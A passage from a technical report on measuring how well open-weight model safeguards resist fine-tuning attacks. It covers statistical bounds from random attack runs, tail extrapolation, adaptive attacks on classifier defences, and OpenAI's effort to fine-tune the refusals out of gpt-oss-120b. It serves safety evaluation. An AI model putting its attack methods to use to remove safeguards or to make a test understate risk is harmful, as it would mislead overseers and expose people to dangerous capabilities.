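which for 40 runs at 80% confidence is 0.17. But F is much less uncertain near the highest score than in the middle. With 40 runs, its standard deviation is about 0.077 at the middle scores and 0.024 at the top one. A constant width has to be large enough for the middle, so it is too large at the top, which is the part that determines how strong the best attacks are. At 80% confidence, it allows 17% of draws to beat the best of 40 runs, while the rank-based band allows about 10%. The gap widens with more runs, because quadrupling n only halves the constant width.

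The upper limit of every such band becomes useless once k is large enough. If F at the highest observed score could be so low that F^k falls below 0.5, the median attacker with k draws might beat everything the evaluator saw, so the upper limit jumps to the highest possible score. Lourie and colleagues found that at 80% confidence this happens when k exceeds about n/6.25, so bounding the curve up to k draws takes about 6.25k runs. This threshold depends on the ranks of the scores, not their values, so the rule should carry over to harmfulness scores.

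A 40-run test can therefore bound the median result of an attacker who makes up to six draws. For seven or more, the upper limit on the harmfulness score is 1, the highest possible score. Covering ten draws would take 63 runs, and covering 40 draws would take 250. The constant-width band gives a useful limit for up to three draws with 40 runs and 12 with 400, compared with six and 64 for the rank-based band.

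The rule is stricter than the earlier 4.3 runs per attacker draw, even though that figure was for 95% confidence, because the band has to be correct along the whole curve. The simpler bound is better for an evaluator who has one attacker budget in mind. With 40 runs, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the median of the best result from nine draws is no higher than the observed maximum. The band is more useful for comparing two safeguards across a range of budgets. Lourie and colleagues tentatively call the evidence for a difference weak if one band excludes the other's estimated curve, fair if each band excludes the other's estimated curve, and strong if the bands don't overlap, in each case over a substantial part of the curve.

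The exact guarantee assumes continuous scores, so ties weaken it. An evaluator who scores every run that breaks the utility constraint as zero creates many ties. Lourie and colleagues say that constant-width bands remain valid in this case, but they don't know whether their own bands do. Chen and Zhou proved that the simple bound from the highest score also remains valid with ties, though it may be looser than necessary.

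Better analysis of the same runs cannot overcome these limits for either method. Estimating how well an attacker with hundreds of draws would do requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail.

### Every bound depends on the search distribution

"Distribution-free" means that the bounds hold for any distribution of scores, but they still depend entirely on the search distribution, from which the evaluator draws configurations. Suppose the evaluator searches learning rates across a range that spans a factor of 1,000, and attacks succeed only in a window whose top is 1.5 times its bottom. If the evaluator draws learning rates evenly on a logarithmic scale, 5.9% of draws fall inside the window. If they draw evenly on a linear scale, and the window starts at a hundredth of the highest rate in the range, only 0.5% do. Forty runs would all miss the window 9% of the time with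 logarithmic sampling and 82% of the time with linear sampling. The evaluator would correctly report the same limit of 7.2% in both cases.

Bai and colleagues call the estimated share of bad configurations "meaningless" unless there is a reason for the chosen sampling distribution. The share is zero if the distribution never picks a bad configuration and one if it picks only bad ones.

A skilled attacker doesn't choose configurations by sampling from the evaluator's distribution. If that distribution is broad, a configuration with a schedule like the one that broke TAR might have a probability of one in ten thousand, too low for any practical number of random runs to rule out.

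Bai and colleagues give an example of this, though they use it to show the method's strengths. They tested whether a control system with four uncertain parameters is stable. All 4,603 random draws were stable, so with 99% confidence at most 0.1% of the parameter space is unstable. Yet the system's equations show that it isn't stable at any point where the first parameter is exactly 0.01. These points have no volume, so random sampling almost never hits them, but anyone who reads the equations can find them.

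The best observed score can also be far from the worst case even when only a small share of attacks would beat it. A run gets near the strongest configuration only if every setting is close to its best value. If there are five continuous settings and each must be within 5% of its range on either side of the best value, only one draw in 100,000 qualifies, and a 95% chance of at least one such draw takes about 300,000 runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of settings, whereas the bound on the share of better attacks doesn't depend on how many settings there are.

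The choice of distribution can also distort comparisons between safeguards. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier with several optimizers. When they searched one set of values, Adam did worse than simpler optimizers. When they also varied another of Adam's settings, all the optimizers performed about equally well. Statistical tests supported both conclusions, because the tests only measured the uncertainty within each search. Likewise, one safeguard could appear stronger than another only because the search distribution rarely includes the settings that break it.

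Developers could exploit this, even by accident. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance depends on the distribution of attackers simulated in training. An evaluator who drew random runs from that distribution could get a very low bound but would learn little about other attacks.

### Choosing and reporting distributions

Evaluators can partly answer the objection by giving plausible attacks more weight. One reason to use a uniform distribution instead is that, as Bai and colleagues showed, it needs the fewest samples to guarantee getting close to the maximum score when the evaluator knows only that scores change at a limited rate. But evaluators usually know more than that, and "uniform" has no fixed meaning until they choose between an ordinary and a logarithmic scale.

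Published attacks are one source for the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) lists fine-tuning attacks, with details such as the number of steps, from all the earlier studies its authors knew of that attacked open-weight language models with more than a billion parameters. The listed runs can be longer than a successful attack needed, so weights copied from them would lean towards long training. The list also describes what researchers did, and attackers may prefer cheaper methods. The default settings of popular fine-tuning software are probably a better guide to what unskilled attackers would do. For a broad distribution, other evaluators could adopt the range and sampling rule that Hossain and colleagues give for each setting in TamperBench.

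An evaluator can calculate how far the attacker's distribution can differ from the evaluator's before the bound stops being useful. If the attacker is at most M times as likely as the evaluator to pick any configuration, each of the attacker's draws succeeds with probability at most M × p. After 40 failed runs, the upper bound on an attacker's chance of success in 10 draws rises from 53% when M is 1 to 79% when M is 2 and 99% when M is 5. In the grid of 5,040 equally likely runs, M is 5,040 for an attacker who goes straight to one of them. Weighting helps only if it makes M small for the attackers that matter.

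The other reply is to report a separate bound for each of several distributions, for example one based on default settings, one on published attacks and one that covers the whole space. Readers can then use the bound for the attacker closest to the one they worry about. Each bound is less precise, though, because it uses only its own runs. If an evaluator divides 40 runs equally between two distributions and every attack fails, the bound for each is 13.9% per draw instead of 7.2%, and an attacker who makes 10 draws from either could succeed up to 78% of the time. With five distributions and eight runs each, the bound is 31% per draw. A 40-run test can probably support two distributions at most.

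The evaluator should publish the distributions before the first run. Otherwise they could try several and report the one with the lowest bound, and the stated confidence would no longer hold. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) recommends that machine-learning researchers explain how they chose the ranges and distributions for their searches. For a safeguard test, this explanation should include the scale for each setting, the pool of training examples and the reason for each weight, so that critics can point to plausible attacks that the distribution makes too rare.

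## Extrapolating from observed runs to stronger attacks

Forty random runs can bound the median result of an attacker who makes about six such runs. To predict what an attacker with 400 runs would achieve, the evaluator has to make an assumption about the tail of the score distribution, where the rare, strongest attacks lie. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, limits the shapes a tail can have. Engineers use it to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

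### Three shapes for a maximum

Averages of many independent values tend to follow a bell curve, whatever distribution the values come from. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is a similar law for maxima. If the distribution of the highest of n independent scores, after suitable shifting and rescaling, settles into a fixed shape as n grows, that shape belongs to one of three families.

| Family | Tail of the scores | Effect of ten times as many runs |
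|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Thins out about exponentially | Adds a roughly constant amount to the best score |
| Fréchet | Thins out more slowly, as a power of the score | Multiplies the best score by a roughly constant factor |
| Reverse Weibull | Ends at a finite limit | Divides the gap to the limit by a roughly constant factor |

In the reverse Weibull family, the probability that the best score is at most y is exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for any y below the limit a. A harmfulness score can't exceed 1, which rules out the Fréchet family and makes the reverse Weibull the natural candidate. The evaluator still needs to know whether a is closer to 0.45 or to 0.95, which the bound of 1 doesn't settle.

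Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, describes the usual way to fit a tail. The analyst picks a high threshold u, such as the 95th percentile, and keeps only the scores above it. The amounts by which they exceed u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution,

P(score > u + y, given score > u) = (1 + ξy/τ)^(−1/ξ),

where τ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means a Fréchet tail and zero means a Gumbel tail. A negative ξ means that scores end at u + τ/|ξ|.

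This limit is very sensitive to ξ. With u at 0.30 and τ at 0.10, the limit is 0.50 if ξ is −0.5 and 0.80 if ξ is −0.2. For ξ above −0.5, the standard error of the estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√m, where m is the number of scores above the threshold. If an evaluator fits the top ten of 48 runs and estimates ξ at −0.2, the standard error is about 0.25, which is too large to distinguish a limit of 0.50 from one of 0.80, or from no limit at all.

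Zhou ran into this problem when measuring the toxicity of language models' answers. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, 100 scores exceeded the threshold, and adding noise to a model's input appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. The fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, so the effect almost vanished. By Zhou's calculation, reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 in ξ takes about 393 scores above the threshold for each model, far more than most evaluators of fine-tuning attacks could collect.

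### Scores near the best settings

An evaluator can use fewer runs by assuming more about the process that generates the scores. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) derives the tail of the score distribution for one such process, random search over training settings. The same researchers developed the rank-based confidence bands for tuning curves.

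Leave aside the noise from seeds for now, and let β be the highest score that any configuration reaches. At the top of a smooth hill the slope is zero, so the score g(x) of a nearby configuration x falls off with the square of its distance from the best one, x*:

g(x) ≈ β − ½ Σ λᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)²,

where λᵢ measures how sharply the hill curves along direction i. The configurations that score above y therefore fill an ellipsoid around x*, and each of its radii is proportional to √(β − y). If γ directions matter, its volume is proportional to (β − y)^(γ/2). Any smooth search distribution is nearly even across a small region, so the chance of landing in the ellipsoid is proportional to its volume. This gives

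P(score > y) = ((β − y)/(β − α))^(γ/2),

where α is the score at which the formula reaches 1. It is a generalized Pareto tail with ξ = −2/γ.

The best of k runs has an even chance of staying below y when (1 − P(score > y))^k is one half. For large k, this happens when P(score > y) is about 0.69/k, so the typical gap between the best run and β is

β − y ≈ (β − α)(0.69/k)^(2/γ).

The gap therefore shrinks as k^(−2/γ). The table shows how much γ matters when β is 0.8 and α is 0.2.

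| γ | Typical gap after 48 runs | Increase in runs that cuts the gap to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 0.009 | 10 times |
| 4 | 0.07 | 100 times |
| 6 | 0.15 | 1,000 times |

Real scores also vary with the seed. Lourie and colleagues add a normally distributed error to each score and call the result the noisy quadratic distribution. When higher scores are better, its four parameters have these meanings:

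- β is the average score of the best configuration.
- α, together with β, determines how much of the search distribution lies near the top.
- γ is the effective number of settings. Settings that hardly affect the score near the top don't count, and in all their experiments γ was smaller than the number of settings they varied.
- σ is the standard deviation of the scores when one configuration is run with different seeds.

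When scores are noisy, the k^(−2/γ) rule holds only while the gap is large compared with σ. After that, the best score rises mostly because more runs give more chances of a lucky seed, and it can exceed β. An evaluator's worst case includes lucky seeds, so it is higher than β. If σ is 0.1, the best of 20 runs of the best configuration averages about 0.19 above β.

### Tests on ordinary training

Lourie and colleagues trained models with 1,024 random configurations on each of three tasks. They then looked for the score beyond which the noisy quadratic matched the data.

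| Model and task | Settings varied | Share of runs in the matching part |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with 33 million parameters, trained to predict web text | 6 | 44% |
| DeBERTaV3, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 5 | 57% |
| ResNet18, trained to classify images | 8 | 34% |

In all three tasks, the fitted curve stayed inside the 95% confidence band around the observed one. The two matched over a much larger region than a theory about the area right around a peak might suggest. To check the noise assumption, eight ResNet18 configurations, ranging from good to bad, were each trained 128 times. The scores followed a bell curve for all but the worst configuration, and σ was nearly constant among the better ones.

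They also tried to extrapolate from only 48 of the 1,024 runs for each task. The rank-based bands became useless after 8 runs, while the noisy-quadratic bands remained informative beyond 48. The noisy-quadratic bands also contained the true curve wherever the rank-based bands did. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one sample of 48 runs per task and the researchers chose by eye where each fit should start.

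The estimates of γ were low, at 1 for DeBERTaV3 and an older version of that model, and 2 for three image classifiers. If fine-tuning attacks behave the same way, the best of 48 random runs will usually be very close to whatever local maximum in attack strength the runs have found, so extrapolation would add little. Most of the remaining risk would come from local maxima that the runs missed.

### Forecasts across prompts

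Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from a small set of test prompts to predict whether any of a much larger number would get a harmful answer. They measured each prompt's elicitation probability, p, the chance that the model answers it with the harmful behaviour, because yes-or-no results carry little information when no test prompt gets a harmful answer.

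Their Gumbel-tail method converts each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). If the highest scores behave like the tail of a distribution in the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls linearly as ψ rises. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it. For example, if one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴, the size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the linear fit, it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The method therefore forecasts a p of about 0.002 for the best prompt in 10,000 and 0.017 for the best in 100,000.

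For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues used the Gumbel-tail method on between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. Underestimates, which make a model look safer than it is, occurred in 34% of cases with the Gumbel-tail method and 72% with the simpler one.

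In most of these tests, p was the chance that the model would produce one specific sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers and looked for a keyword that a useful answer would contain. The forecasts in that experiment were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which the highest p was below 0.5 in the small test and above 0.5 in the large one.

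Jones and colleagues also used forecasts to decide whether to spend a budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. An evaluator could similarly use forecasts to decide which of two attack methods to use for the remaining runs. A wrong forecast would then waste some of the budget but wouldn't produce a false claim of safety.

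In every forecast, the researchers assumed that the later prompts came from the same distribution as the test prompts and that nobody adapted them to the model's answers. Attackers do adapt their prompts, a problem the researchers leave to later work. The method also relies on only ten scores and gives no margin of error.

### Estimating rare outputs with fewer samples

A model may also refuse the same prompt 9,999 times and comply once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, always choosing the most likely next word, and gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it produced 10,000 varied answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

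Generating 10,000 answers per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that complies more often, sampled answers from that version, and corrected for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/1,000 of a success. In symbols, the estimate from k answers is

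(1/k) Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x),

where h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are its probabilities under the original and the unsafe version. The average is correct for any unsafe version that can produce every harmful answer the original can. But if the two versions differ too much, a few answers with large weights dominate the sum and make it noisy. Angell and colleagues therefore searched for a version close to the original that still complied often. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

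They also predicted the worst case on new prompts. They had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest risk among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the split was random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both groups. The method also used the observed distribution of risks directly instead of extrapolating its tail.

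An evaluator could also apply importance sampling to attack settings, and would know the weights exactly because the evaluator chooses both distributions. Suppose a learning-rate window makes up 5.9% of the declared search distribution, and the evaluator draws half of 40 runs from it. Each success inside the window counts as 0.059/0.5, or 0.118, of a success. Ten successes there and none elsewhere give an estimated success rate of 10 × 0.118/40, or about 3%. This saves runs only if the evaluator already suspects where attacks succeed.

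Importance sampling can also fail without an obvious sign. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest outputs, methods that search over inputs often found no input that produced the output, so they estimated its probability as zero. A method that recombines pieces of the model's internal activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method was usually more accurate when errors in both directions counted about equally. The activation method could do better when underestimates counted much more, as they might in a safety test.

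### Whether the assumptions hold for fine-tuning attacks

These studies all concern prompts, outputs or ordinary training. No published work appears to have fitted a tail to the scores of fine-tuning attacks on a safeguard. The fine-tuning of DeBERTaV3 comes closest, but nobody had trained that model to resist fine-tuning. TamperBench has thousands of scores from real attacks, but Hossain and colleagues chose most of the settings adaptively, and tail fitting requires independent draws. The random trials at the start of each search are independent, but there are too few of them to fit a tail.

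Noise is one reason to doubt that the noisy quadratic would carry over to fine-tuning attacks. Lourie and colleagues note that σ has to be small for their result to apply. For ResNet18, it was about 0.12 percentage points of error, but some attacks on RepNoise and TAR nearly failed with one seed and succeeded with another. In those cases, the safeguard seems to either break or hold, rather than produce results that follow a bell curve around an average.

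The utility constraint also changes the derivation, which assumes that the best configuration lies inside the search space, where the slope is zero. The strongest permitted attack may instead lie right at the limit on lost ability, with harmfulness still rising as the attack crosses it. The score then falls linearly with distance from the limit and quadratically in the other directions, so P(score > y) shrinks as (β − y)^((γ + 1)/2). The formula keeps its form, but the constraint acts like one extra setting and slows the approach to β. The same happens if the best training length is the longest one allowed.

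Graders with bounded scales cause a different problem. The toxicity scores in Zhou's study ran from 0 to 1, and for one model many were near 1. The fit to that model's highest scores gave a ξ of about −1, which reflected the end of the scale. Zhou converted each score s to log(s/(1 − s)), which spreads out the values near 1, and ξ became −0.18. But the quadratic formula also predicts a ξ of −1 when γ is 2. An evaluator who finds that value in harmfulness scores can't tell from ξ alone whether the attacks have reached their best settings or the scores have reached the top of the grader's scale. The second explanation is unlikely if the estimated limit is well below 1.

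### Regions that no run reached

Even if all these assumptions hold near the observed scores, the fit can miss a separate group of strong attacks. Suppose scores across most of the configuration space rise to a single broad peak of 0.40, while a region holding 2% of the space contains attacks that score 0.80. The chance that 48 random runs all miss that region is 0.98^48, or 38%. If they do, the noisy quadratic may fit the observed scores very well, and the evaluator reports a limit near 0.40 with a narrow confidence band. An attacker who makes 100 random draws has an 87% chance of reaching the stronger region.

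A test of fit can't reveal this mistake, because the observed scores do follow the fitted curve. The theorem allows for several hills, but it describes scores close to the highest peak, and none of the observed scores are. Even if one run lands in the region, a single high score reveals little about the hill's shape. Getting ten runs there would take about 500 runs in total.

After 48 randomly sampled runs, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at most about 6% of draws would beat the highest observed score. This bound allows for an unseen, higher-scoring region that makes up 2% of draws. The fitted limit is more informative only because it assumes no such region exists.

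Some evidence suggests that safeguards have separate weak points. RepNoise held up in its developers' own attacks, which all used harmful examples, but fine-tuning on harmless examples largely undid it. A tail fitted to the attacks with harmful examples would have contained no information about attacks with harmless ones, or about attacks that don't involve fine-tuning, such as pruning and model merging, which Tse and colleagues also want a worst-case analysis to cover.

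### An earlier dispute about image classifiers

Researchers argued over a similar extrapolation in 2018. An attacker can often make an image classifier mislabel an image by changing the pixels slightly. The smallest change that any known attack finds is an upper bound on the smallest change that would work, because a better attack might need less. Developers want a lower bound, a size below which no change can succeed.

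Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an image can change before its label could flip. The score divides the classifier's margin, the lead of the correct label over a rival, by the fastest rate at which the margin can change near the image. If the margin is 2 and can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, no change smaller than 0.5 can flip the label. To estimate the fastest rate, they measured the rate at 1,024 random points near the image, kept the highest value, and repeated this 500 times. They fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and used its upper limit as the estimate.

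The fits passed a standard test in nearly all cases. For at least 96% of images on two large classifiers, the score was below the smallest change that attacks had found, as a lower bound should be. On a third classifier, 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target label, had a score above the smallest change found by the researchers' strongest attack. The researchers point out that the excess was fairly small, but it occurred even with 512,000 measurements per image and target label.

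Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The paper's counterexample is a defence that rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels before classification. This barely changes the image or the classifier's vulnerability, but it makes the output flat almost everywhere, with jumps only at the edges between levels, which random points almost never hit. Every measured rate of change is therefore zero, and the CLEVER score indicates a very robust classifier. Replacing the jumps with very steep ramps satisfies the method's formal assumptions without solving the problem. Goodfellow adds that a user who gets a good score can't tell whether the classifier is robust or the estimate is wrong.

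*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), the developers' reply, says that CLEVER is for designers who know how their own classifier processes an image and can therefore calculate the rates as if the rounding step weren't there. They tested this on a large classifier with two such defences, rounding and image compression, and neither raised the scores. Weng and colleagues concluded that this removes the concern. It does so only for defences the evaluator knows about, and Goodfellow had already granted that an informed user might correct for those. The objection still applies when nobody knows that something is hiding the steep places.

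*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) later compared CLEVER with a method that computes guaranteed limits. CLEVER's estimates of the fastest rate were about 1% too low on average. In one network, however, CLEVER's estimate was about 127 at one point in training and below 4 at all the others, and only the guaranteed method showed that the 127 was wrong. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) gives an exact method for a common type of network, but also proves that even approximating this rate is very hard in general.

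Evaluators of fine-tuning attacks have no comparable method for checking an extrapolated worst case. Training a safeguard against the usual attacks can also hide its weaknesses from random runs, much as Goodfellow's rounding step does.

### Using a fitted tail

An extrapolation can still give an evaluator a reason to continue testing. If the best of 48 runs scores 0.45 and the fit predicts a median of 0.70 for the best of 400, the safeguard is probably weaker than the observed scores suggest, and more runs can check the prediction. A fit that levels off at 0.47 is much weaker evidence of safety than the first fit is of vulnerability, because the fit covers only the kinds of attack in the 48 runs.

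The evaluator can test the method by fitting the first 24 runs and comparing the forecast with the best of the other 24. This would show if the fitted tail has the wrong shape, but not if both halves missed a region of attacks. Fitting each type of attack separately keeps a common weak type from hiding a rare strong one. But splitting 48 runs among four types leaves 12 for each, and if half of those are in the tail, the evaluator has six scores per type to estimate four parameters.

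## Concentrating on a few attacks designed by experts

Random sampling and tail extrapolation cover only the kinds of attack in the evaluator's search distribution. A specialist can study the safeguard, form a hypothesis about where it is weak, and build an attack outside that distribution. The schedule that broke TAR came from this kind of work.

Suppose each run sampled from the search distribution has a one-in-10,000 chance of being a successful attack. Forty random runs then have a 0.4% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000 runs. Now suppose a specialist divides the same 40 runs equally among five independent ideas, each with a one-in-five chance of working. At least one idea works 67% of the time. The one-in-five figure is invented, and a real specialist could be much less successful. But even if each idea has only a 1% chance, the specialist succeeds about 5% of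 the time, still 12 times as often as random sampling.

### Adaptive attacks on image classifiers

The approach comes from research on attacks against image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. It also recommends counting the best attack on each image. If two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the images, each leaves it with 50% accuracy, but an attacker who picks the right one for each image leaves it with 0%. Someone who fine-tunes a language model can do the same by keeping several attacked copies and putting each harmful request to all of them. An evaluator with several expert attacks should therefore also take the best score on each request and report the average across requests.

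By 2020, the developers of nearly all new defences were testing them with adaptive attacks of their own. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen such defences from leading conferences and got past every one using existing techniques. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, wrote down why the original tests might have missed something, tried an attack based on that guess, and revised it after each failure. Their final attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had used.

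One of the thirteen defences detects manipulated images by rejecting any image if random noise changes the classifier's prediction too much, or if moving the image to another label takes too many steps. In the original tests, one standard attack succeeded 8.5% of the time and a close variant more than 32%. Tramèr and colleagues expected a gap of only a few points, so they read the code and found that the attack program left out a standard step.

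Their own attack blends the original image with a confidently misclassified version until the result passes both checks. At first they tried 1,000 different blends, which sometimes failed because the right one contained less than 0.01% of the misclassified version. But because they understood the two checks, they could tell from which one failed whether to add more of that version or less. This let them halve the range repeatedly instead of trying a much finer set of blends, and 14 halvings are enough to reach that precision. The attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 0% on one standard set of images and below 1% on another, and the defence detected none of it.

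Tramèr and colleagues warn against turning their attacks into a standard list. They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it, so passing known attacks is only a "useful sanity check". They also argue that no automated tool can replace attacks designed by hand, but their evidence for this is mixed. AutoAttack, the best automated tool at the time, had been tried on four of the same defences and fell clearly short on two. An evaluator without a specialist would still have learned a good deal from it.

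*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) extended the argument to language models, where stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a model reads).

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b is the main example of a developer using expert attacks to test an open-weight model before release. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, too small to train a comparable model from scratch. A million dollars would pay for 20,000 of the small fine-tuning attacks that Casper and colleagues describe, at $50 each. OpenAI concentrated on one method, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

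The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. With "mild hyperparameter tuning", refusals fell to nearly 0% and general ability held up. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in two dangerous domains.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Specialist tasks, with a web browser | 264 hacking puzzles, with a terminal and a browser |
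| Main tests | Four tests of knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting | Professional-level puzzles and five simulated networks |
| Comparison models | OpenAI's o3 without refusals; DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking | o3 |
| Result against o3 | One point higher on one test, lower on the other three | Lower on the puzzles; both at 0% on the networks without hints |

In early biology experiments, the model trailed human experts most at finding errors in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI added training for that skill. The model still fell short of the experts. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it scored about level with o3 on average and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528. Most of the improvement came from removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser.

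Neither helped in cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused the test tasks and seldom gained from browsing. The gain on professional puzzles was within the margin of error. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. OpenAI also tried training on solutions from a stronger model and having the model choose among several next steps, but no alternative added more than four percentage points. A curve fitted to repeated attempts suggests the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set.

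The paper describes the main training runs and a few alternatives but doesn't give the number of runs, seeds or discarded settings. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds only that the team consulted colleagues about the best training settings and changed them when necessary. Readers therefore can't tell whether the reported result is the best of a few runs or of many.

### The release decision

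OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" level in either domain. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The August 2025 version of the paper says the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The abstract of the version published at the 2026 ICLR conference says instead that the results led OpenAI to believe the net new harm was limited.

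The case for release was that the fine-tuned model scored lower overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High, and that existing open-weight models came close to gpt-oss in biology, so releasing it would add little.

The second part is fairly well supported, because gpt-oss had only a small lead, and even that was exaggerated, since OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools. But the argument gets weaker each time developers use it. According to the paper, a series of releases that each add a little can still bring open-weight models to a dangerous level.

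Any weakness in the attack makes the model look safer than it is. The researchers name several, including small training sets, simple tools and no attempt to restore the hazardous documents filtered out of the original training data. The model card describes the biology tests as measuring "upper-bound capabilities", but says that the cybersecurity results are probably lower bounds. Both sets of results are lower bounds, since a better attack could have raised either score.

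### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI showed its method to SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Together, these reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent.

METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and classed six as urgent:

- Run further checks on ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. An earlier version had overestimated performance.
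- Fine-tune on data more like that test.
- Show how scores change when the model gets more computing time to answer.
- State what computing power, skill and data a less well-funded attacker would have.
- Report refusal rates before and after the attack, and separate refusals from lack of ability.
- Publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High.

METR considers the first five done and the last only partly done. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them or explain how it had set them. In any expert test, outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the release unless the threshold is published. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's table adds up to eight.

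OpenAI accepted the reviewers' suggestions only if it could carry them out within 14 business days. A nondisclosure agreement also gave OpenAI approval over the review that METR published. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though it removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request. OpenAI did not ask METR whether an attacker with more resources than OpenAI had assumed could make the model dangerous.

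OpenAI also turned down three urgent recommendations, which the model card lists. One was to let the model choose the best of several answers in all the tests. OpenAI had done this in some tests and expected little benefit from doing it in the rest.

### Testing capability instead of refusals

The gpt-oss study measures how capable the model becomes after its refusals are removed and it gets extra training in dangerous subjects. It claims that the model still stays below a certain level of ability. The study is not evidence that the refusals are durable, because the first step removed them.

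An evaluator testing how durable refusals are wants the cheapest attack that works, and so tries many short runs with different learning rates, prompt formats and datasets. An evaluator testing how dangerous a model could become instead fixes a large budget and looks for the highest score achievable within it. Learning rate still matters, but so do the quality of the specialist data, the tools and the number of attempts per task. These last three are hard to reduce to a grid of settings, and each run may cost thousands of times as much as a short run. That favours a few attacks planned by people who know both the subject and the training method.

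A harmfulness score stops rising once the model complies fully, but a capability score can keep rising as the attacker adds data or tools. The utility constraint also matters less when scoring capability, because an attack that ruins the model's general ability will usually lower its score on difficult biology or hacking tasks.

Expensive runs make it harder to account for luck. The confidence intervals in the gpt-oss paper reflect variation in the model's test results, not variation between training runs with different seeds. An evaluator with the budget for only three long runs can test three ideas with one seed each or one idea with three seeds. For a capability study, testing three ideas is probably better unless short trial runs have shown large differences between seeds.

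When a safeguard works by keeping knowledge out of the model, a capability test also needs a control. An attacker with enough specialist data can teach a model things it never knew, so a high score reflects the data as much as the safeguard's performance. Running the same attack on a version without the safeguard separates the two. If the protected model needs ten times as much training to reach the same score, the safeguard has made the attack harder, even though it eventually failed. OpenAI had a rough control of this kind in o4-mini, a closed model similar in general ability to gpt-oss. It had reduced some biology data by about half in gpt-oss's training, but not in o4-mini's. With refusals removed from both, the two models scored about the same in biology, so the reduction had little effect.

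### Open-weight releases in late 2026

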